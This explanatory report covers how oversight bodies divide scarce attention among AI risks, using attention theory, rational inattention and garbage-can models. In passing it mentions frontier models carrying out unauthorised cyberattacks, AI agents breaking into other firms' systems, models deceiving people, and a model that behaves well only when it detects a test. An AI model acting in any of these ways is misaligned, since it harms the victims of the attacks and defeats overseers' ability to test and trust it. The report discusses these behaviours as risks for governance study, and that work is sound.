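# How Legislatures, Regulators and Corporate Boards Allocate Limited Attention Across AI Risks

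## What attention means in an oversight body, and which AI risks compete for it

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon argued in his lecture *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to rabbits multiplying until lettuce runs short and has to be allocated. The blog Conversable Economist, in *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015), reprints another point from the lecture, that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient, since a newspaper takes hours to read on top of its cover price. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a science subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, moderated the session.

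The legislatures, regulators and corporate boards that supervise artificial intelligence (AI) are recipients in Simon's sense. They have a fixed number of sitting days, staff and experts, however many warnings they receive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a catalogue of 1,725 documented AI risks, most of which fall into 24 categories. A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 15 hours in total according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). If the senators had divided that time evenly among the 24 categories, each category would have received about 37 minutes over the two years.

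Lack of time only partly explains what oversight bodies neglect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal study of how AI might help Congress supervise federal agencies, treats Congress's shortage of attention as fundamental. But it adds that some legislators may not want to oversee agencies at all, because oversight hurts them politically or because they would rather blame the agency afterwards. Better tools for reading and sorting would save legislators time but would not make them more willing to oversee agencies.

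### From noticing a risk to acting on it

The organisation theorist William Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, defined attention as the noticing, encoding, interpreting and focusing of time and effort by decision-makers on issues and answers. Issues are problems, opportunities and threats, and answers are the proposals, routines and programmes available for dealing with them. In an oversight body, attention is the time and effort that decision-makers spend noticing, interpreting and acting on an issue. Encoding means fitting what one has seen into a category that the organisation already uses. For example, officials could classify a model that finds flaws in banking software as a matter of cybersecurity, financial stability or product safety, and their choice largely determines which office reviews it.

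In oversight, executive attention means attention from people who can commit the whole body: chamber leaders and committee chairs, agency heads, chief executives and directors. An agency analyst can study a risk for a year without the agency deciding anything about it. Ocasio's later article *Attention to Attention* explains that neuroscientists use the phrase for one of three kinds of attention in the brain, alongside selective attention and vigilance.

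A risk passes through three stages, and it can stall at any of them. First, somebody in the body notices it. Then it reaches the agenda, the set of issues the body is actively considering. Then the body acts, by passing a law, opening an investigation, imposing a fine or holding back a product. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, 18 of which had published a report. Those states had noticed AI and put it on an agenda, but neither step amounts to regulating it. The paper also cites earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, though a state that already cared about the subject would be more likely to do both.

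Congress in December 2026 was stuck between the second stage and the third. Several bills and discussion drafts were circulating, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas could become law, whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Lawmakers were paying attention despite this lack of agreement. A body can also examine a risk at length and decide to leave it alone, which from outside looks much the same as never having considered it.

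### What each body can do

A legislature makes law, controls public spending and investigates, usually by calling witnesses and demanding documents. Its subject matter is almost unlimited, so AI has to compete for its time with taxes, wars and hospitals. A regulator applies law that the legislature has passed. It can write detailed rules, inspect firms and penalise them, but only on the subjects that the law places within its jurisdiction. A board of directors supervises the management of one company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and can demand internal information that outsiders may never see. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, however, so they consider harm to other people chiefly because of law, liability, reputation or the company's own charter.

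Legislatures, regulators and boards have different ways to address the risk of a cyberattack by an AI system. Congress could require companies to report such incidents, one of the proposals AP lists. A regulator could then check compliance and punish companies that failed to report. The board of the company that built the system could order management to delay its release. None of the three can easily do the others' work, and a reporting rule achieves little if the regulator has no inspectors or the directors never hear of the incident.

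### The competing risks

Some of the risks concern what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can do or help people do. Someone might use a model to develop a biological or chemical weapon. A criminal or a state might use one to break into computer systems, and AP reports that frontier models have also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. Automated AI research means models do more and more of the work of building their successors, which could make development too fast for overseers to follow. Manipulation covers large-scale persuasion and deception, whether by people using models or by the models themselves.

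Other risks do not depend on AI becoming more capable. Systems that screen job applicants or patients can treat some groups worse than others or leak private data. Chatbots and image generators can expose children to sexual material or encourage them to harm themselves. Employers may replace workers faster than those workers can find other jobs. Power may concentrate in the few companies or governments that own the strongest systems. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and households may pay part of the cost through their bills.

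All of these reach the same legislators at the same time. According to AP, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called on Congress to protect children, prevent a surge in electricity costs, and address intellectual property, censorship and public education. Meanwhile, advocates and some senators were pressing Congress on human control of AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

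The categories of risk also overlap. Saeri and colleagues separate "weapons and cyberattacks", where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, from "dangerous capabilities", where the harm could come from misuse, a system with the wrong goals, or an accident. They concede that a model helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They also count competition between AI developers as a separate risk, although it mainly makes other harms more likely. Any tally of which risks get attention therefore depends partly on how the person counting defines each risk.

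### How researchers measure attention

Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they count signs of it at different stages. A mention in a document is evidence that a body noticed a risk, a hearing or an hour of board time is evidence that the risk reached its agenda, and a statute or a fine is evidence that it acted. Two studies can reach different conclusions about whether a body neglects a risk just because they measured different stages.

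Hearings have the longest record as a measure of attention. For a 1993 book, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones coded more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings to trace attention to nuclear power, pesticides and other subjects. The method, which *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman) describes as very simple, is to record a minimum of information about every activity on a topic. *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) documents the dataset that grew out of this work. The dataset covers all congressional hearings since 1946, and its great strength is that it allows comparison over decades.

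Hearing counts achieve that reach by leaving out detail. A count records the Senate's six AI hearings as six entries, without showing that 21 witnesses shared the 15 hours, or that one hearing dealt with the future of journalism and another with election deepfakes. It also omits anything that followed. A total combines hearings held for different purposes. *C-QUERI* (2025), which introduces a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, lists shaping the legislative agenda, supervising agencies and staging partisan conflict among their functions. A tally of public hearings also misses those held in private. AP mentions two hearings in which lawmakers heard from the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, only one of them public.

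Bill counts have a different weakness. Introducing a bill takes little of a chamber's time, and a bill to ban superintelligence counts the same as a bill to commission a study. Enacted laws are a stricter test. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a rise from one state-level AI law in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. But a statute doesn't show which risks legislators weighed and dropped, or whether a regulator enforces it.

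Agenda time is a closer measure of attention in Simon's sense. For boards, the best evidence of it is the minutes. In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe research by Tuggle and colleagues that used the minutes of 210 firms to measure how directors divided discussion between monitoring management and new business. Few outsiders can do the same for an AI company, because boards seldom publish their minutes. Even where hours are available, they are an imperfect measure, because twenty minutes of slides in each of six meetings counts the same as two hours with experts who disagree. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) argue that the quality of attention matters as well as the amount, including whether it stays on a subject, how richly people understand that subject, and whether different parts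 of the organisation are attending to the same thing.

Staff numbers and budgets show what a body could examine, which may differ greatly from what it does examine. They are also hard to divide by risk. For example, a specialist who tests models for hacking ability produces evidence on both misuse and loss of control, so there is no clear way to split their salary between the two.

Text counts take little effort and cover many risks at once. Migineishvili and colleagues matched each risk in the 18 state committee reports to a standard list. They coded a statement that individual data might leak, but not one that data privacy is important. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of the reports, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 13 per cent. No report discussed AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones. In the research literature they used for comparison,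 57 per cent of documents covered cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 48 per cent covered conflicting goals. They call such frequencies "only a rough proxy of attention", and a passing mention counted as much as a chapter. They therefore also scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in particular sectors, giving zero for absent, one for brief and two for substantial. Across the 18 states, the benefits of AI in government services earned 30 of a possible 36 points and the risks 21. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, so they are poor evidence of what state legislators worry about now. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that federal documents are uneven too, with more on system security than on most social and environmental risks.

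### Why equal time is the wrong target

Uneven coverage can be sound risk management. Saeri and colleagues cite two widely used risk management guides that support prioritising some risks over others. Under the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organisations must triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. Under the international standard ISO 31000, they should rank risks by expected harm, calculated as likelihood multiplied by impact, and spend effort in proportion to it.

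Dividing hours in proportion to expected harm is better than dividing them equally, but it leaves out tractability (how far effort reduces a risk) and existing coverage. Let *E* be the expected harm from a risk, and let *r*(*h*) be the share of that harm that *h* hours of a body's time would remove, given what everyone else is already doing. The body gets the most from its hours when *E* × *r*′(*h*), the harm that one more hour would remove, is the same for every risk it works on. Suppose one risk carries 100 units of expected harm and another hour would remove a thousandth of it, while a second carries 20 units and another hour would remove a hundredth. The hour should go to the second, where it removes 0.2 units instead of 0.1. Proportional effort is right only in special cases, such as when each doubling of hours removes the same additional share of every risk.

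But nobody knows these quantities well. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 risk categories using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The five most severe risks were nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030, if organisations took no further measures specific to AI, differed a little more: 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, 18 per cent for the centralisation of power and 12.8 per cent for false information. The margins of error overlap, and "catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which few legislators would treat as equal. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

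When the surveyed experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for competition between developers fell by about ten percentage points, to 7 per cent, while the estimate for the centralisation of power was still 11 per cent. This might mean that competition is the more tractable problem. The drop might also reflect safeguards already under way, or the fact that the highest-rated risks had more room to fall. According to the paper, the survey's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

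Even specialists do not worry about risks strictly in order of severity. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, though it ranked twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. The second possibility supports an older objection to ranking by expected harm. Migineishvili and colleagues draw on legal scholarship to argue that regulation based on risk assessment tends to overlook harms that are hard to quantify, including those that fall on marginalised groups. Legislators also answer to voters, who are entitled to care about a risk for reasons that a ranking by expected harm leaves out.

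The right division of time therefore differs between bodies. A health regulator has good reason to put privacy, discrimination and overreliance first, since the experts rated health care highly vulnerable to all three. It can leave bioweapons to others, provided someone else is working on them. The board of an AI company can leave electricity tariffs to utility regulators, but it has to oversee the company's unreleased models itself because most public bodies have never seen the test results.

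## How an organisation's attention differs from one person's

The members of a legislature, regulator or board read different documents, answer to different people and meet at fixed times. Advice about priorities often instead imagines one sensible person who surveys all the risks and then divides the hours among them. Economists have worked out what that person would do, and their answer is still a useful standard for judging organisations.

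### One decision-maker with limited capacity

The economist Christopher Sims developed the main theory, which he called rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, so they have to choose what to stay vague about. He measured capacity in bits, as engineers do for telephone lines and internet connections. One bit is the amount of uncertainty that one toss of a fair coin resolves.

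In the simplest version, a decision-maker faces several independent risks and is unsure how large each one is. Their uncertainty about each risk follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For each risk, *v* is the variance before any study, *D* is the variance afterwards, and *w* is the stakes, meaning the loss from each unit of remaining variance. Reducing the variance from *v* to *D* takes ½ log₂(*v*/*D*) bits of information, so each bit cuts the variance to a quarter (Fulton, 2017, *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*). The decision-maker wants to minimise the sum of *wD* across all the risks, using no more than *K* bits in total.

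The next bit of capacity helps most on the risk with the largest remaining weighted uncertainty, *wD*. The best plan is therefore to study that risk until its *wD* falls to the level of the second largest, then study both together until they reach the level of the third, and so on until the capacity runs out. Every risk studied then has the same weighted uncertainty left, a cutoff called θ. Risks that started below θ get no capacity. In symbols, *wD* = min(θ, *wv*), where *wv* is a risk's starting weighted uncertainty.

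In an invented example, a legislator has 3 bits of capacity and four AI risks, whose weighted uncertainties (*wv*) are 16, 4, 2 and 1. The first bit goes to the largest risk and lowers its *wv* from 16 to 4. The second bit is split between the two risks now at 4 and lowers both to 2. The third is split among the three risks now at 2 and lowers them to about 1.26, so the legislator gives no attention to the fourth risk.

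| Weighted uncertainty before study | Attention in bits | Weighted uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total: 23 | 3 | 4.78 |

The legislator deliberately ignores the smallest risk and loses little by doing so. A risk can fall below the cutoff because its stakes are low or because people already understand it well. Attention here means learning, so a grave danger that needs no more study might still require much action.

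Suppose a chamber divides the same 3 bits equally between two committees, one for the two largest risks and one for the two smallest. The first committee leaves a loss of 2.83 on each of its risks and the second leaves 0.5 on each, for a total of 6.66, which is 39 per cent worse than the single legislator's result. The second committee spends time on the risk that the legislator rightly skipped, while the first runs out of capacity on the risk that matters most. The even split causes the extra loss, because giving 2.67 bits to the first committee and 0.33 to the second would bring the total back to 4.78.

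If each committee has 3 bits of its own, the loss falls to 2.35. One person with 6 bits would do better, at 1.68, but people can't double their capacity, whereas a chamber can hire more staff. Dividing the work therefore wastes capacity when the total is fixed and the shares don't match the risks, but it helps when it brings in more people.

### Where the calculation stops applying

*Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics* (Sims 2010) described the approach as still at an early stage, and one of its limits matters a great deal for AI. *Rational Inattention* (Sims 2006) separated information that people already have but do not use from information that somebody must pay to create. Sims imagined the head of a drug company who could approve a clinical trial, approve a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each question has two equally likely answers,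 each answer provides exactly one bit of information, though the trial costs vastly more than stepping outside. Limited capacity, in Sims's sense, explains why a regulator leaves a safety report unread. More reading time won't help if nobody ran the safety test, because the obstacle is then money, access or legal power.

Another weak point is the assumption that uncertainty is Gaussian, or follows a bell curve. Sims complained that economists often made this assumption where they could not justify it. It suits losses that grow with the square of the error but is badly suited to rare catastrophes, because variance is a poor measure of a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

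AI risks are also not independent. Fulton recounts an example from Sims in which someone who needs to know only the sum of several quantities should let their errors about the separate quantities offset one another, even if the quantities are unrelated. In Fulton's general solution, people pay attention to combinations of the quantities rather than to each one in turn. An AI regulator might do best to study a cause that several risks share, such as a model's tendency to ignore instructions, even if nobody lists that cause as a risk. *Multivariate Rational Inattention* (Miao, Wu and Young, 2022) presents a method for problems with many variables that change over time. In three economic models, the method produced some results qualitatively different from those in earlier work, so the simple cutoff rule may not carry over to harder cases.

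People also adjust their attention less than the standard model predicts. In an experiment, Caplin and Dean varied how much subjects stood to gain from paying attention, and the subjects' mistakes changed less than predicted. If legislators behave similarly, they will increase their study of a risk by less than the calculation calls for when they see evidence that it is more serious than they thought.

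### What delegation adds

Organisations get round the limits of one person's attention by dividing up the work. According to Jonaityte and Warglien, James March and Herbert Simon explained in their 1958 book *Organizations* that senior people make broad decisions that narrow what their juniors have to consider, and that the division of labour gives each person a task small enough to attend to properly.

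Specialists in an organisation notice different things. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 1958 study by Simon and a colleague, which showed that industrial executives noticed the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's tasks and goals. An office for child safety and an office for cybersecurity could read the same report about a chatbot and disagree in good faith about what the problem was. A single reader might miss one of the two problems, but one who noticed both could compare them without consulting anyone else.

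Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner apply the distinction between serial and parallel processing to government. A person, a full legislative chamber and a board all handle difficult matters serially, or one at a time. Committees and agency offices work in parallel, so a legislature can study chatbots, chip exports and electricity bills in the same week. But only the full chamber can pass a law, so the committees' work eventually joins a single queue. Adding committees would let a legislature learn more but would not give it more floor time. Friction when issues join the queue is one reason the attention of a full chamber or board tends to shift late and suddenly.

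Working serially is also politically useful because it can hold a coalition together. Richard Cyert and March argued in 1963 that an organisation's members usually have conflicting goals, and that the organisation copes by attending to those goals in turn. In Jonaityte and Warglien's example, a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers deals first with one and then with the other. A government could likewise promote its AI industry one year and restrain it the next without settling which goal takes priority, though a person who did this would look confused.

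Organisations also have measurement systems that help managers notice problems. In a study of accounting departments in seven organisations, Simon and his colleagues found that managers used the figures both to judge how well they were doing and to decide which problems to look into. A manager who investigates only the figures that are out of line can monitor hundreds of units. But this works only for things that somebody already measures. A regulator that counts consumer complaints will see a surge in complaints about chatbots, but its figures will not reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

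### Ocasio's three principles

Ocasio built on this work in his attention-based view of the firm. He argued that explaining what a firm does requires explaining how it distributes its decision-makers' attention. He set out three principles, each at a different level.

Under the principle of focus of attention, what individual decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they are concentrating on, and concentrating on one matter makes them less likely to notice or act on others. Practice relieves this a little, as when a learner driver becomes able to change gear without thinking. An inspector can likewise work through a familiar checklist with attention to spare, but an unfamiliar AI system will take all of the inspector's attention.

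Situated attention is the idea that people's focus depends more on their situation than on their character. Ocasio took his evidence from field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered even less where there was a single piece of litter, or where someone seemed to have swept the litter into a line. They also littered less after seeing an accomplice of the experimenters drop litter in a clean place. If people were copying others, they would have littered more, so Cialdini's team concluded that the lone piece of litter had drawn attention to the rule against littering. By the same reasoning, a senator might ask about different aspects of an AI system at a televised hearing than in a closed briefing with engineers.

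The third principle, the structural distribution of attention, is that an organisation's rules, resources and relationships determine which people encounter which issues, and where. Ocasio reinterpreted Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large American company, where proposals passed through initiating, integrating and corporate stages, and managers at each stage defined the situation differently. An AI company could have the same trouble. Suppose an engineer sees a model behave strangely in a test, the engineer's manager reports a fault that may delay the launch, and the chief executive is asked to choose a launch date. Only the engineer has thought about the strange behaviour, even though all three have paid attention.

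The theory is very general, which makes it hard to test. In *The attention-based view*, Brielmaier and Friesl (2022) reviewed 173 articles based on the theory and found that researchers had learned a good deal about structures but had largely overlooked the settings in which people allocate their attention, such as board meetings. Many of the findings also have more than one possible explanation. For example, several studies link the diversity of a firm's top managers to what those managers attend to and to how the firm performs, but Brielmaier and Friesl point out that a broader change in the firm's direction might have caused both.

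Some of the best evidence comes from banking. Joseph and colleagues describe research by Mack and others on American banks between 2002 and 2010, which included the mortgage crisis. Banks whose top managers kept their attention focused and consistent were more likely to respond by cutting their exposure to property loans. This suggests that an organisation benefits from staying on a subject as well as from noticing it. But well-run banks may have both stayed focused and cut their exposure for some other reason.

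### The garbage can

Ocasio's account leaves room for managers to design good structures, but an older, more pessimistic theory gives more weight to timing. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied "organized anarchies", where goals are inconsistent, nobody fully understands how the organisation gets results, and people drift in and out of decisions. They had universities mainly in mind, but thought the description fits any organisation some of the time, and public ones especially. It is a fairly good description of a legislature dealing with AI. Members disagree about what they want from the technology, few can say which rules would work, and attendance changes from one hearing to the next.

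"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes an organisation as four streams: problems, solutions, participants, and choice opportunities, or occasions when it has to decide something. Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. Solutions can exist before the problems they are meant to solve. For example, a senator who has wanted a new technology agency for ten years might propose it as the answer to deepfakes, then chatbots, then cyberattacks.

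Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems, run over twenty periods. In each period, every decision-maker works on the available choice nearest to completion, and each problem is attached to a choice by the same rule. The organisation makes a choice once its members have put in enough energy to deal with all the problems attached to it. The simulation covered 324 situations, which differed in who could take part in which choice, which problems could be attached to it, how much energy senior people had, and how much work the problems needed.

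A choice could end in one of three ways. In resolution, the participants work on the attached problems and solve them. In oversight, meaning overlooking rather than supervising, they decide quickly while the relevant problems are attached to some other choice. In flight, the problems delay a choice and then move to a more attractive one. The participants can then decide because nothing difficult is left. For example, a committee might argue for months over liability for AI harms, see that argument move to a different bill, and then pass its own bill easily.

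On average, the simulated organisations left only one of their ten choices unmade, but 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 per cent of choices resolved any problems. Important choices resolved problems less often than unimportant ones. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86 per cent of the important choices that arrived early ended in oversight or flight, compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant ones. One type of organisation, which allowed any problem to be raised in any choice but gave each choice a single decision-maker, made almost all its decisions while solving almost none of its problems. The number of AI bills a legislature passes may therefore be a poor measure of how many problems it has solved.

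When each problem had access to only one choice, 58 per cent of choices resolved problems, compared with 26 per cent when problems could go anywhere. However, the restriction also left problems unattached to any choice for longer. Committee jurisdictions involve a similar trade-off.

All these figures depend on the rules that Cohen and colleagues wrote into the program. The simulated decision-makers move to whichever choice is closest to being finished, and only the organisation's structure can give some problems priority over others. A rough order of priority still emerged. In organisations where important problems had access to more choices, 44 per cent of the important problems that arrived late were solved, against 25 per cent of the unimportant ones. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, called the original by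 far the most influential simulation of its kind. Its influence isn't evidence of how often real legislatures decide by oversight or flight, and nobody has counted this for AI. The model does show that busy people can make many decisions without solving the problems they face.

### When ignoring a task is efficient

In the garbage can model, neglect is an accident of timing, but it can also result from good design. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) found in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* that an organisation may concentrate on a few tasks and ignore others that are equally important, even when its members all want the same thing and its designer makes no mistakes.

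An organisation's attention differs from one person's because its members have to coordinate. In a company with separate managers for engineering, purchasing and sales, each manager learns things that the others don't know. March and Simon described two ways to coordinate them. Under coordination by plan, everyone follows an agreed schedule and has little need to talk. Under coordination by feedback, managers respond to news as it arrives and tell their colleagues what they have done, which takes up meeting time.

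Meeting time and initiative reinforce each other. Managers who get enough meeting time to be heard can respond freely to local news, because their colleagues will learn of it and adjust. The more freely they respond, the more their colleagues need to listen. Managers who aren't heard have to keep close to the plan, so their colleagues would learn little by listening to them. An organisation may therefore achieve more by giving a few managers a lot of attention than by giving every manager a little.

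Dessein and colleagues measure how strongly each manager responds to local news on a scale from 0 to 1. The best value is

α = φ / (φ + β(*n* − 1)*e*^(−λ*t*))

where φ is the importance of adapting to news, β is the cost of poor coordination, *n* is the number of tasks, *t* is the meeting time that the task receives, and λ is how quickly meetings inform people. The term *e*^(−λ*t*) is the chance that a colleague still doesn't know what the manager did. When attention is scarce and coordination matters, α rises slowly at first as *t* increases, then faster, and then levels off.

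As an invented example, suppose an organisation has four equally important tasks, with φ = 1, β = 3 and λ = 1 per hour, and a task causes a loss of 1 if its manager ignores all local news. Without meetings, the total loss is 3.6. Three hours of meetings reduce it to 3.24 if shared equally among the tasks, or to 3.01 if devoted to one task. With twelve hours, sharing equally is better, reducing the loss to 1.24, compared with 2.70 if one task gets every hour.

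An organisation differs most sharply from a single decision-maker in how it divides scarce attention. Sims's decision-maker, facing four identical risks, would give each the same attention however scarce attention was. In the model of Dessein and colleagues, a short-staffed organisation does better to focus on one, and when the tasks are identical it hardly matters which. When tasks differ in importance, the organisation attends to the most important ones, so a task that becomes slightly less important can lose all the attention it was getting.

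An organisation can follow a set plan for tasks it isn't paying attention to. For example, a regulator that spends its meetings on cyberattacks could handle privacy with fixed reporting forms and deadlines. This is reasonable while privacy problems stay much the same from year to year, but dangerous when they change quickly, because nobody has the authority or the meeting time to depart from the plan.

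Concentrating attention on a few tasks is best only if the returns to attention do not fall too steeply at the start. Even then, each extra hour on a favoured task eventually adds less than the one before, so an organisation with more time should attend to more tasks. It should also spread its attention more widely if it is small, if its tasks depend less on one another, or if responding to news matters more. As an organisation's total number of tasks grows, the number that receive attention can fall.

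Applying this to AI oversight takes some caution. Dessein and colleagues modelled production, in which sales depends on purchasing, but oversight of AI bias may depend very little on oversight of AI bioweapons. The less two risks are related, the weaker the case for ignoring one of them. The model also assumes shared goals, which party politics rules out in most legislatures. The paper's real-world evidence consists of company case studies and the growth of top executive teams at Fortune 500 firms, which have almost doubled in size in recent decades. That growth fits the prediction that easier communication spreads attention more widely, though it could have other causes.

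### Individual biases and organisational failures

Two biases affect how individuals judge risk. Availability bias is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a recent scandal seems more probable than a disaster that has never happened. Scope neglect is failing to care in proportion to the number of victims. In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Some psychologists add that people have a finite pool of worry, so concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

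Both biases take effect before anyone allocates time. In the opening example, scope neglect distorts the stakes *w* and availability bias distorts beliefs about how large the risk is, so a legislator could follow the cutoff rule perfectly and still study the wrong risks.

Organisations can also fail even when every member judges well. Messages can get lost on the way up. If a warning has to pass through five people who each forward nine warnings out of ten, only 59 per cent of warnings reach the top. Problems can also go unaddressed because no unit treats them as its responsibility. Cohen and colleagues measured this as problem latency, the time during which part of the organisation recognises a problem but nobody considers it relevant to any available decision. A model that gives users dangerous medical advice could remain a latent problem for years if the health regulator regards it as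 software and the technology regulator regards it as medicine.

People also feel less responsible for acting when they think others could act instead. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. When information is useful to a whole committee, each member is similarly tempted to leave the reading to someone else, because they all benefit from it. When responsibility is divided this way, an organisation's major decisions may grow out of many small ones without the board or any single officer having made them, as Simon observed in a passage that Ocasio quotes.

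Strategic silence, unlike a lost message, is the deliberate withholding of information. In a 2016 study of the phone maker Nokia, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy found that middle managers who feared their superiors gave them overly optimistic reports about the company's software. Joseph and colleagues discuss research by Bartel and Rockmann, who argue that attention suffers in a crisis when colleagues do not trust one another enough to share information. Pay can have a similar effect even when no one is afraid. Jonaityte and Warglien cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding one task more highly draws attention away from the others. A safety team whose bonuses depend on shipping a model on time has a reason not to look for problems in the final week.

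Whether a group corrects its members' biases depends largely on how it reaches a decision. Suppose five commissioners vote on whether a risk is serious, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong only 16 per cent of the time. If a shared bias raises each commissioner's chance of error to 70 per cent, the majority will be wrong 84 per cent of the time, so voting makes the bias worse. But if any commissioner who sees the truth can prove it to the others, the group is wrong only when all five are, which happens 17 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and five commissioners who have all read the same alarming article may be no better than one.

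Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed the experimental research in 1996 and found no general answer to whether groups are more or less biased than individuals. It depended on the bias, the kind of task and how the group combined its members' views. Collecting opinions before the discussion starts, as the Delphi method does, helps to keep errors independent, but it can't remove a bias that all the members already share.

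Groups handle some AI risks much better than others. An engineer who finds a flaw that lets a chatbot leak private data can settle the argument by demonstrating it in a meeting. A colleague who believes that future models might escape human control has nothing as conclusive to show, so the group will probably fall back on what most of its members already think.

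## How incidents and warnings bring a risk onto the agenda

Officials can easily set aside a warning that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, might break into other companies' computers. Once some agents have done it, nobody can call it impossible, and officials have a date, a victim and a company to question. A government may neglect a risk for years and then take it up within weeks, even if the evidence has grown slowly all along.

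### How pressure builds up

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) traces these late shifts to the way officials handle information. Officials have more information than they can use, because interest groups and agencies compete to supply it. Ideally they would combine many indicators into a weighted average and change policy in proportion. In practice they tend to fix on one or two indicators and ignore the rest, which Jones and Baumgartner call "indicator lock". Errors accumulate until something forces officials to look at what they have missed. For example, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

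Officials respond too little to most signals and too much to a few, a pattern Jones and Baumgartner call disproportionate information processing. Institutions make it worse by adding friction, the effort or resistance that delays a response. In the United States, a bill's supporters have to win over both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Opponents may not bother to block a small change, but they will mobilise against a large one. Supporters can mobilise too, and once a measure looks likely to pass, others may join them and push it further than the evidence alone justifies.

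In a simple model by Baumgartner, a government's response to a warning depends on the total strength of all the warnings so far. Until that total passes a threshold *C*, the response to a warning of strength *S* is λ*S*, where λ is a small fraction that represents friction. After that, the response is β*S*, where β represents amplification. Suppose a warning of strength 2 arrives every month, with *C* = 10, λ = 0.1 and β = 3. The response is 0.2 in each of the first five months and 6 in the sixth. The sixth warning gets thirty times the response of the fifth although it is no stronger, and an observer who had missed the earlier warnings would attribute too much of the response to it.

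Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare the process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds. When the plates slip, the force of the movement depends more on the accumulated pressure than on any last push. In government, the resulting pattern of long stability with bursts of change is called "punctuated equilibrium."

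The pressure needed to get a new issue onto the political agenda also varies. It rises during a war or an economic crisis, and falls when the issue is related to something officials already care about. A warning about AI hacking might therefore get onto the agenda when legislators are worried about cybersecurity, but not during a recession. Governments are also slow to withdraw attention, and may keep an agency or a budget they created for a problem long after the problem has eased.

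### Measuring sudden change

Researchers test this theory by looking at how changes in policy or attention are distributed. If governments responded in proportion to a large number of independent problems, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The central limit theorem explains why: the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve even if none of them follows one. Friction should instead produce more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve has.

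The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for any normal distribution. Suppose attention to a risk does not change in nine periods out of ten, and in the tenth it rises or falls by an amount *a*, with rises and falls equally likely. The variance is *a*²/10 and the average fourth power is *a*⁴/10, so

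kurtosis = (*a*⁴/10) / (*a*²/10)² = 10.

If a change came only once in a hundred periods, kurtosis would be 100. The amount *a* cancels out, so kurtosis measures how concentrated change is in a few periods but does not measure the size of the changes.

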